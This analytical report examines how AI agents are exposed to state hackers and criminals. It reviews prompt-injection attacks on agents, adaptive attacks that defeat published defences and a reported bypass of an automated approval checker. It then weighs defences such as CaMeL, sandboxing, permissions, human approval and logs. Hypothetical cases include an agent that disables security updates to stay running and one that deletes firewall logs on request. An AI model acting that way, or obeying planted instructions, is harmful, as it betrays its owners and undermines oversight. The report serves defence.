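The evidence on permissions comes mainly from demonstrations. Even an agent limited to its user's permissions, as Copilot is, can expose a lot, because many employees have access to files they have never opened, and the agent can find those as easily as any others. Recorded Future's *Emerging Enterprise Security Risks of AI* (March 2026) predicted that the first data breach through an agent would very likely happen at an organisation that had kept the default permissions. This is a security company's forecast, and the public accounts of the Binance theft have too little detail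 to test it.

The evidence that lasting memory or letting agents instruct other agents raises exposure is weaker, and comes mostly from researchers' demonstrations. Recorded Future reports that agents on Moltbook disclosed potentially sensitive details about their owners, including names, hardware and software. The agents weren't necessarily under attack, but these details would help an intruder plan one.

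Requiring users to approve an agent's actions often adds little protection. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of the agent's permission requests. Most requests are probably safe, so this figure doesn't prove carelessness. But in a study of 1,053 paid testers, a research company replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated checker blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

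The testers weren't risking their own code, so an employee approving real payments might be more careful than they were. Anthropic was also arguing for its automated checker. Still, the results give reason to doubt that an employee would catch one bad invoice among forty.

Users rejected 39 percent of the whole plans Claude showed them, compared with 3 percent of individual requests. This may be because people have more reasons to dislike a plan, such as a poor design. Even so, a company would probably do better to ask an employee to approve every new bank account than every payment.

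### Who state hackers are likely to target

OpenAI treats some users, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, as more exposed than others. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional setting for them that turns off or limits features that could send data out, including live web access, images in answers, connectors and file downloads. OpenAI introduced the setting for organisations in February and extended it to personal accounts in June.

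Willison (2026) quotes Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of security, who wrote that the mode is for people at higher risk "due to who they are, what they work on", or the data they handle. OpenAI considers it unnecessary for most users. Willison infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably stop a determined enough attacker from getting data out. This seems right, since the mode would otherwise be pointless.

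An agent's risk from state hackers can depend heavily on who owns it. Suppose a bakery's agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of facing an attack by a state group, and such an attack would succeed half the time. Its annual risk of a successful attack is 0.005 percent. Suppose a ministry's agent is better designed and resists 95 percent of attacks, but has a 50 percent chance per year of facing one. Its annual risk is 2.5 percent, or 500 times as high. The ministry may therefore need to give up features that the bakery can safely use.

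The main risk for officials and defence suppliers is that an agent leaks their information. Russia's FSB targeted the French armed forces ministry's email accounts for years, and the hackers Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard stole a drone maker's software. An official's email assistant would be useful to a spy even if it couldn't change anything. Journalists and dissidents face a similar risk, since governments have long spied on both. A leak from a journalist's agent could do the most harm to a source, who never chose to use the agent. For all these people, blocking the routes by which data could leave is a good first step, and Lockdown Mode is designed to do that.

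Volt Typhoon appeared to be preparing to disrupt American infrastructure, so a water utility should worry more about an agent that can operate equipment than about one that can read reports. Recorded Future describes a hypothetical attack in which someone puts instructions in the weather data used by agents that manage a power grid, causing surges and blackouts. Operators might never think of that data as untrusted.

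People who maintain widely used software may have few secrets worth stealing, but they can publish updates that thousands of organisations will install. A maintainer's coding agent shouldn't hold a credential for publishing releases, even if the project is a hobby.

Cryptocurrency firms and their customers are unusual because an agent's ability to make transactions may itself be what a state group wants. According to the OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade*, Binance has begun letting outside agents, such as ChatGPT and Claude, trade on users' accounts without built-in loss limits. Users can set limits by giving the agent a separate subaccount. The entry records no losses and mainly covers the risk of bad trades, but a hijacked agent could also make bad trades.

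Some people don't realise they are targets. A consultant whose client makes parts for warships has some of that client's plans in their mailbox, but may think the business is too small to interest a spy. The Binance hackers similarly started with engineers' computers rather than the exchange's wallets. Exposure depends on whose secrets and systems an agent can reach, as well as who owns it.

### Personal agents at home and at work

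The consultant has no security team to choose safe settings, watch for odd behaviour or investigate incidents. A personal agent also often has access to both work and private accounts, so a single instruction injected into a family email could expose a client's documents.

OpenClaw shows how quickly such agents can spread. TechTarget reports that the security firm Bitsight found 679 copies exposed to the public internet on 27 January 2026 and 31,674 on 8 February, about 47 times as many. Another security firm, SecurityScorecard, counted 40,214 and considered 63 percent of deployments vulnerable, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. The firm's own summary, *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*, says it flagged 35.4 percent. The figures may come from different dates or measure different flaws, but even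 the lower one would mean more than 10,000 agents.

These counts cover only agents that strangers could reach over the internet, usually because the owner had set them up badly. They don't measure how many people used OpenClaw safely, and they date from when it first became popular. An intruder might be able to take over a vulnerable copy without prompt injection, so SecurityScorecard considers access and exposed infrastructure a more immediate danger than the agents' autonomy.

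HEAL Security reports that SecurityScorecard observed two state groups, North Korea's Kimsuky and Russia's APT28, operating "in proximity to" exposed copies. This is weak evidence of an attack. The researchers acknowledged that hackers might have been running some of the copies themselves or already controlled the machines.

Personal agents often store credentials badly too. In an article reposted by longform.social, Jeremy Kirk, director of threat intelligence at the identity company Okta, said that agents often keep tokens and secrets in their configuration files. The same article describes a flaw that the security firm Noma Security found in how OpenClaw handled group chats. If an owner added OpenClaw to a shared channel, it treated other members' instructions as the owner's. An intruder would then only need to join the consultant's project chat to give the agent instructions.

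Employers can be exposed to these problems without knowing it. Conscia, a security company, reports that Bitdefender's monitoring found OpenClaw on corporate devices, and Cyera's *The OpenClaw Security Saga* describes employees connecting it to company email and cloud services. The agent may then have an employee's access while the employer has no record of its instructions, memory or add-ons.

It is harder to say how common this is. Several surveys suggest that unapproved AI use is widespread, but they measure different things:

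- In October 2026, Hale (2026), in *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever*, reported that half of workers used unapproved tools every month.
- In June, Udinmwen (2026), in *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly*, reported that two-thirds of office workers admitted to secretly using banned AI tools.
- Microsoft's *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI Agents* (2026) puts the share of employees who have used unapproved agents at 29 percent. The figure comes from a mid-2025 survey of about 1,700 data security professionals, who are unlikely to be typical employees.
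- TechInformed cites an April 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance in which 82 percent of enterprises had unknown agents in their systems and 65 percent reported agent-related incidents in the past year. A company that sells security for agents commissioned it.

The two higher figures for workers cover AI tools in general, including chatbots that can't open a company's files or send its emails. Microsoft's figure is more relevant but old, and agents have become much more popular since. Given these surveys, a large organisation would be unwise to assume it has no unapproved agents. The surveys don't show how many of those agents have all three parts of the trifecta.

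Banning personal agents may not help much if employees use them secretly and are then slow to report strange behavior. A company that offers an approved agent with limited permissions at least has a chance of seeing what it does.

### Dependence on a few providers

Microsoft reports that more than 80 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had active agents built with its tools in November 2025. It counted an agent as active after even one use or automatic run in 28 days. Still, a serious flaw in one company's platform could affect a large part of the American economy.

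Agents that run on different companies' models may still be vulnerable to the same attack. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs tested 72 prompt injection scenarios for Anthropic, ten times each, using attacks tuned against Claude Opus 4.7. The attacks succeeded 19 percent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when it ran with full access. They almost never worked against Anthropic's newer models, even without extra safeguards.

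A default setting can also give many users the same weakness. In August, Anthropic made its automated checker, auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans. None of Trajectory Labs' attacks had succeeded with auto mode on, but Trajectory Labs hadn't tuned them against it, so their failure was a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do. Later in August, Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, reported that Johann Rehberger had found an attack that he said beat auto mode 80 percent of the time.

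The main argument for large providers is that they can fix all their users' agents at once. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, and Anthropic fixed a flaw in Claude's web access in 2026 after a researcher used it to extract a user's name, city and employer. OpenClaw has no central update system, so owners install its fixes unevenly, according to Claw Times. Willison adds that OpenAI can monitor all its users for new kinds of attack, which should shorten the time each one works.

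This is a strong argument against leaving ordinary users to maintain their own agents. It is weaker for someone a spy has singled out, because an attack used once against one ministry may never form a visible pattern. A provider also can't fix a flaw it doesn't know about, and EchoLeak took months to repair even after Aim Labs reported it.

Concentration also affects the size of a breach more than the average number of companies exposed each year. If 1,000 companies use one platform with a 1 percent chance per year of a breach that exposes them all, an average of ten companies a year are exposed. If they were split evenly among ten equally secure platforms that failed independently, the average would still be ten, but the chance of at least one breach in a year would rise to about 10 percent, and each breach would expose only 100 companies. A large provider can probably afford better security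 than ten small ones, which favours concentration, but it is also a more attractive target.

A single company choosing a platform should care more about the platform's security than about how many others use it. But a government has to consider all its ministries together, because if they all run their agents on one platform, a state group that breaks into it could read the whole cabinet's correspondence.

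## Which defences hold against a patient, well-funded intruder?

A persistent intruder will probably fool any model eventually, so an agent's owner should judge a defence mainly by what the intruder can still do afterwards. Removing one part of the lethal trifecta meets that standard, because an agent that can't send data out can't leak it, even after an intruder fools it. Many owners want to keep all three parts, and the table lists the main defences open to them.

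| Defence | Stage it mainly interrupts | What a persistent intruder still has | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to resist | Initial access | More attempts, and all the agent's powers once one works | Some refusals of legitimate work |
| Filters | Initial access | More attempts, as above | Delayed messages |
| Separating instructions from data | Initial access, taking data or money | False facts in what the agent reads, or a real user's computer | Fewer finished tasks, more preparation |
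| Narrow, short-lived permissions | Privilege escalation, lateral movement | Whatever the current job allows | Administration and interrupted work |
| Isolated environments | Lateral movement, command and control | Anything kept inside the environment | Less access to useful data and sites |
| Human approval | Taking money or changing things | A tired or deceived approver | Staff time |
| Logs | None directly, though they can shorten persistence | The time until somebody reads them | Storage and staff time |

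### Training and filters

Developers can train a model on examples of injected text so that it carries on with its user's task. They can also add filters, separate programs that check incoming text or outgoing requests. These defences lower attackers' success rates a great deal, as Anthropic found when it tested Opus 4.8 with and without safeguards. But many published results come from attacks not designed to beat the defence being tested.

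In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences, many of them based on training or filtering, with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the defences had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks, but the adapted attacks beat most of them more than 90 percent of the time. NIST, the US standards institute, had seen the same effect in January 2025, when its staff tested an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent in 11 percent of trials, while a new one, developed with British government testers, succeeded in 81 percent. Models have improved since then, but a state group has the time and money to adapt its attacks too.

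Companies should still use both defences, because an intruder who needs many attempts is easier to notice. But the defences sometimes stop legitimate work, and a stricter filter would stop more of it. If a company receives 500 supplier emails a day and its filter wrongly holds 1 percent of them, somebody has to check five messages a day, and a supplier may get paid late.

### Separating instructions from data

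A more ambitious defence prevents outside text from deciding what the agent does. In 2023, Willison proposed using two models, one to plan and act and another to read untrusted content. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere developed the idea into a system called CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". Capabilities are the kind of permission that Hardy wanted users to attach to their requests.

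*CaMeLoT* (2026), a later design based on CaMeL, explains how the original works. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program for the task. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted material and extracts specific information from it. Ordinary software runs the program and labels each piece of information with its source and who may read it. Before using a tool, the software checks those labels against fixed rules.

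Suppose an employee asks the purchasing agent to pay an invoice if it matches the contract. Without seeing the invoice, the planning model writes a program that extracts the supplier's name and the amount, looks up the agreed price, compares the two and pays. Text in the invoice therefore can't add a step such as emailing the contract to a stranger. It could still make the second model, which reads the invoice, report the wrong bank account, but a rule that allows payments only to accounts in the company's supplier records would stop that. CaMeL in effect attaches Hardy's permissions to the facts that a model takes from an email, which ordinary software can track.

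In its designers' own tests, CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, compared with 84 percent for an agent without the defence. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a less favourable rerun, in which CaMeL blocked every attack when its rules were on but completed far fewer tasks. With the rules off, 138 of 141 injections succeeded in one group of tests, so most of the protection there came from the rules and little came from splitting the work between two models. The same paper reports near-perfect security and no loss of usefulness for its own design, RANDORI. That would be a big improvement, but the result needs independent testing because designs tend to do well in tests run by their own designers.

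Some attacks get past every design of this type. If a user tells the agent to pay whatever a document specifies, the agent will pay a fraudulent one and still be doing what the user wanted. *The LLMbda Calculus* finds such cases remaining in four independent systems and describes them as a limit of tracking where information comes from. One of the two successful injections in CaMeL's original tests was such a payment. The other was hardly an attack, since the agent only quoted some hotel reviews word for word and the test's scoring wrongly counted this as following the injected instructions.

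The planning model also needs a description of each tool's output in advance, because it writes the program before receiving any. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, found that the agents became reasonably useful only after the researchers documented every tool's output. The paper calls this a modest, one-time job, which seems fair for a purchasing agent with a dozen tools. The design probably suits a coding agent less well, because that agent's next step often depends on an error message it has just read.

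CaMeL treats every request from its user as trusted. If the Binance hackers had typed their requests on Engineer B's computer, a planning model would have treated them as B's own.

### Permissions and isolation

Limits on what an agent can open apply no matter who gives it orders, so they also work against an intruder using an employee's computer. The usual advice is to give each agent its own identity and only the access its current job needs, then withdraw that access when the job ends. The purchasing agent might get permission to open one supplier's contract for ten minutes.

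Short-lived credentials help most against long intrusions and forgotten keys like LiteLLM's. A spy who wanted a year's access would have to keep stealing new keys and risk discovery each time. Short-lived credentials do much less against a quick theft like the one from Binance, so a company also needs to limit how much an agent can pay out. If the purchasing agent can pay out at most $20,000 a day without a further check, an intruder who controls it for a week can take at most $140,000.

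These limits take work to maintain. Somebody has to decide what each job requires, and because the agent stops whenever they allow too little, they will be tempted to allow more than the job needs.

An isolated environment, or sandbox, lets an agent run programs without reaching the rest of the company's network. If it also blocks outside connections, malware inside it can't contact the intruder for new instructions. But a sandbox only protects what is outside it. The criminals who planted malicious instructions in an AI vendor's evaluation sandbox didn't need to break out, because the vendor had left production keys inside. Similarly, a sandbox can't protect the mailbox from a hijacked email assistant, because the assistant needs access to the mailbox to do its job.

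Isolation can also make an agent interrupt its users less often. In October 2025, Anthropic reported that sandboxing had cut Claude Code's permission requests by 84 percent in internal use, because the agent no longer had to ask before doing things that couldn't affect anything outside the sandbox.

### Human approval

Fewer requests should mean better decisions, since people get worse at refusing as the number of requests increases. Adding a second approver wouldn't stop most dangerous commands from being approved. If two people each refused dangerous commands at the 13.6 percent rate of the testers in the Claude Code study, and decided independently, at least one of them would refuse only about 25 percent of the time.

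Approval works better when requests are rare and the approver can check them against information the agent didn't supply. For example, an employee confirming a supplier's new bank account can ring the supplier on a number from an old contract, so the intruder would have to deceive the supplier too. If the employee sees only the agent's summary of an invoice, they are relying on a model that the intruder may have manipulated.

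The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies say that the system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Otherwise an intruder who hijacked the agent could make it decide that no approval was needed.

None of this helps much against espionage. A company can't ask someone to approve every document its agent opens, and an approver may not recognise a leak in an ordinary-looking reply to a supplier.

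### Logs

Investigators can tell why an agent did something only if its log links the action to the user or text that prompted it, including anything the agent retrieved from memory. CaMeL's labels could provide part of that link, because they already record where each piece of information came from.

The six agencies warn that logs like these grow very large and that much of the content is repetitive, which makes it hard to find anything important. The logs may also contain copies of every confidential document the agent has read, so a spy might want to steal them. Companies will be tempted to delete the logs early, but they would need to keep about 13 months of them to cover the average BRICKSTORM intrusion.

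Intruders also destroy records, as the Binance hackers did. The agencies describe a hypothetical agent that installs software updates and can write to any file. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. The agencies recommend running agents where they can't write to logs, and holding any request to delete records until a person has reviewed it.

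A log helps during an attack only if someone can act on it. In a July follow-up, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also recommended live monitoring, alerts for unusual behaviour and a way to halt the agent.

### The Five Eyes guidance and NIST

Much of this advice comes from *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the six agencies' joint guidance. The agencies belong to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. The NSA (2026) announced the guidance on 30 April and CISA (2026) on 1 May, so summaries may give either date. It groups the risks under five headings:

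- **Privilege:** an agent has more access than it needs, or an intruder steals its identity.
- **Design and configuration:** the owner sets the agent up badly, for instance by checking its permissions once at start-up and relying on the answer from then on.
- **Behaviour:** the agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, or someone manipulates it. An agent with orders to keep a system running might switch off security updates to avoid restarts.
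- **Structure:** a fault or a malicious instruction spreads between connected agents and tools.
- **Accountability:** nobody can work out which agent, person or design choice caused an action.

The agencies mainly advise companies never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, to start with low-risk tasks, and to extend its freedom gradually. They want companies to manage agents within their existing security programmes rather than separately. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all, since a company may find it can simplify the task or stop doing it.

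Until security practices and standards mature, the agencies want organisations to prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". For the purchasing agent, reversibility could mean holding payments until the evening so an employee can cancel a bad one. Reversibility helps against theft and sabotage but doesn't protect secrets, because nobody can take back a contract that a spy has read. An organisation that fears espionage more than theft has to rely on limiting what the agent can open.

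The guidance makes more than 100 recommendations but includes no measurements of how well they work and little indication of which to adopt first, so it is of limited help to a company that can afford only five. One recommendation is to have a second agent check the first agent's tasks, but text that fools one may well fool the other if both run on the same model.

A bigger difficulty is the agencies' main advice, which is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This would rule out the purchasing agent in their own example, which approves payments. The agencies also acknowledge at the start of the guidance that agents already support critical work in defence and infrastructure, so the organisations that state groups most want to attack may be using them for tasks this advice excludes.

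NIST could eventually supply some of the missing detail. The agencies already refer readers to its guidance on "zero trust", an approach in which a system checks each request afresh and doesn't trust anything merely because it is inside the network. In February 2026, NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, whose subjects include how agents should identify themselves and prove what they are allowed to do. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) lists this initiative among several signs that companies will face growing compliance demands, and advises them to start recording how they reduce the risks. Common standards would also help buyers compare agents, which they can barely do with vendors' own test results.

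### What Binance changed

After the theft, Binance first suspended deposits and withdrawals and revoked the affected address's authorisation. According to the most detailed account of what followed, *Binance, uğradığı siber saldırıya dair ilk bulgularını açıkladı* from the Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı, by 3 November Binance had rebuilt the wallet system and the AI tool and disabled the affected employees' credentials and access keys. On 26 November, four weeks after the theft, it announced that withdrawals were working again apart from outages on a few networks, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Reopens Cryptocurrency Withdrawals After October Security Incident*.

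Anadolu Ajansı reports that Binance was reviewing which transactions its signing service would approve. This may be the most important change, though Binance had only begun it. The hackers had used that service to start transactions outside the normal withdrawal process, so suspending withdrawals didn't stop all of those transactions. A cap or delay built into the signing service would limit anyone who reached it, with or without an AI tool.

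Binance is keeping some technical details secret so that other hackers can't use them. This is reasonable, but without those details outsiders can't judge whether the AI tool's new access controls would have stopped the hackers from spreading to two more computers on 20 October.

Constantin reports that Binance said it had stopped 57 suspected North Korea-linked threats in 2026. If all of them had been as serious as the one that succeeded, Binance would have stopped 98 percent of such attacks and still lost $6.3 billion. Most were probably less serious. But an exchange that faces dozens of attempts a year should plan for one to succeed and limit how much the intruder can steal.

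### What governments can add

Governments can collect evidence that no single company has. An AI provider sees its own customers' activity and a victim sees its own systems, but an intelligence agency may be able to read the hackers' messages. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners acknowledge that knowledge of threats to AI agents is still patchy, and that industry reports concentrate on the misuse of AI platforms. They want agencies and major AI developers to pool what they know. But agencies have reason to hold back, since a warning can reveal how they learned of an attack.

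Governments can also require victims to report attacks. Under the European Union's NIS2 directive, organisations in important sectors must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A 2022 US law directs CISA to write similar rules for critical infrastructure. These reports would be most useful here if they included details of whether an AI agent was involved, what it could access and what it had been reading. The public accounts of the Binance theft lack these details. Mandatory reporting can't reveal an intrusion that the victim hasn't noticed, so it will do more to document thefts than quiet espionage.

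The evidence that public blame or sanctions deter state groups is weak. In 2019, the United States sanctioned North Korea's Lazarus Group, a label that covers several hacking teams. North Korean hackers have since carried out their two largest known thefts, from ByBit and Binance. In April 2021, the United States formally blamed Russia's SVR for the SolarWinds attack, imposed sanctions and expelled ten diplomats. Five years later, Anthropic described an espionage campaign consistent with the same group.

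These cases don't prove the penalties had no effect, because outsiders can't count the attacks that a government decided against. A better candidate for success is the September 2015 agreement, in which China and the United States promised not to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The security firm FireEye reported in 2016 that intrusions by China-based groups had fallen sharply. But the fall had begun in 2014, before the agreement, and FireEye thought Chinese military reforms had contributed. By late 2018, Rob Joyce of the NSA was accusing China of breaking its promise.

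Taking back the money might work better than punishment. SecurityWeek's *FBI Says US Seized $1.2 Billion Worth of Cryptocurrency Stolen From Binance* (2026) reports the largest seizure from the theft so far, along with the FBI's accusation that North Korea was behind a separate $400 million theft. Binance and its partners had already frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion. That left between about $2.3 billion and $3.5 billion missing, depending on how much of the seized money was already part of that sum. Even the lower figure is more than North Korea's hackers are thought to have stolen in all of 2025, so the operation probably still looks like a success in Pyongyang.

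Public attribution can help defenders even when it doesn't deter anyone, if it includes technical detail. The 2024 advisory on Volt Typhoon described how the group behaved inside networks, which gave other utilities something to look for. A comparable advisory on a hijacked agent would need to describe the agent's permissions, what it had read and what it did next. No public account of a state operation has yet included all three.
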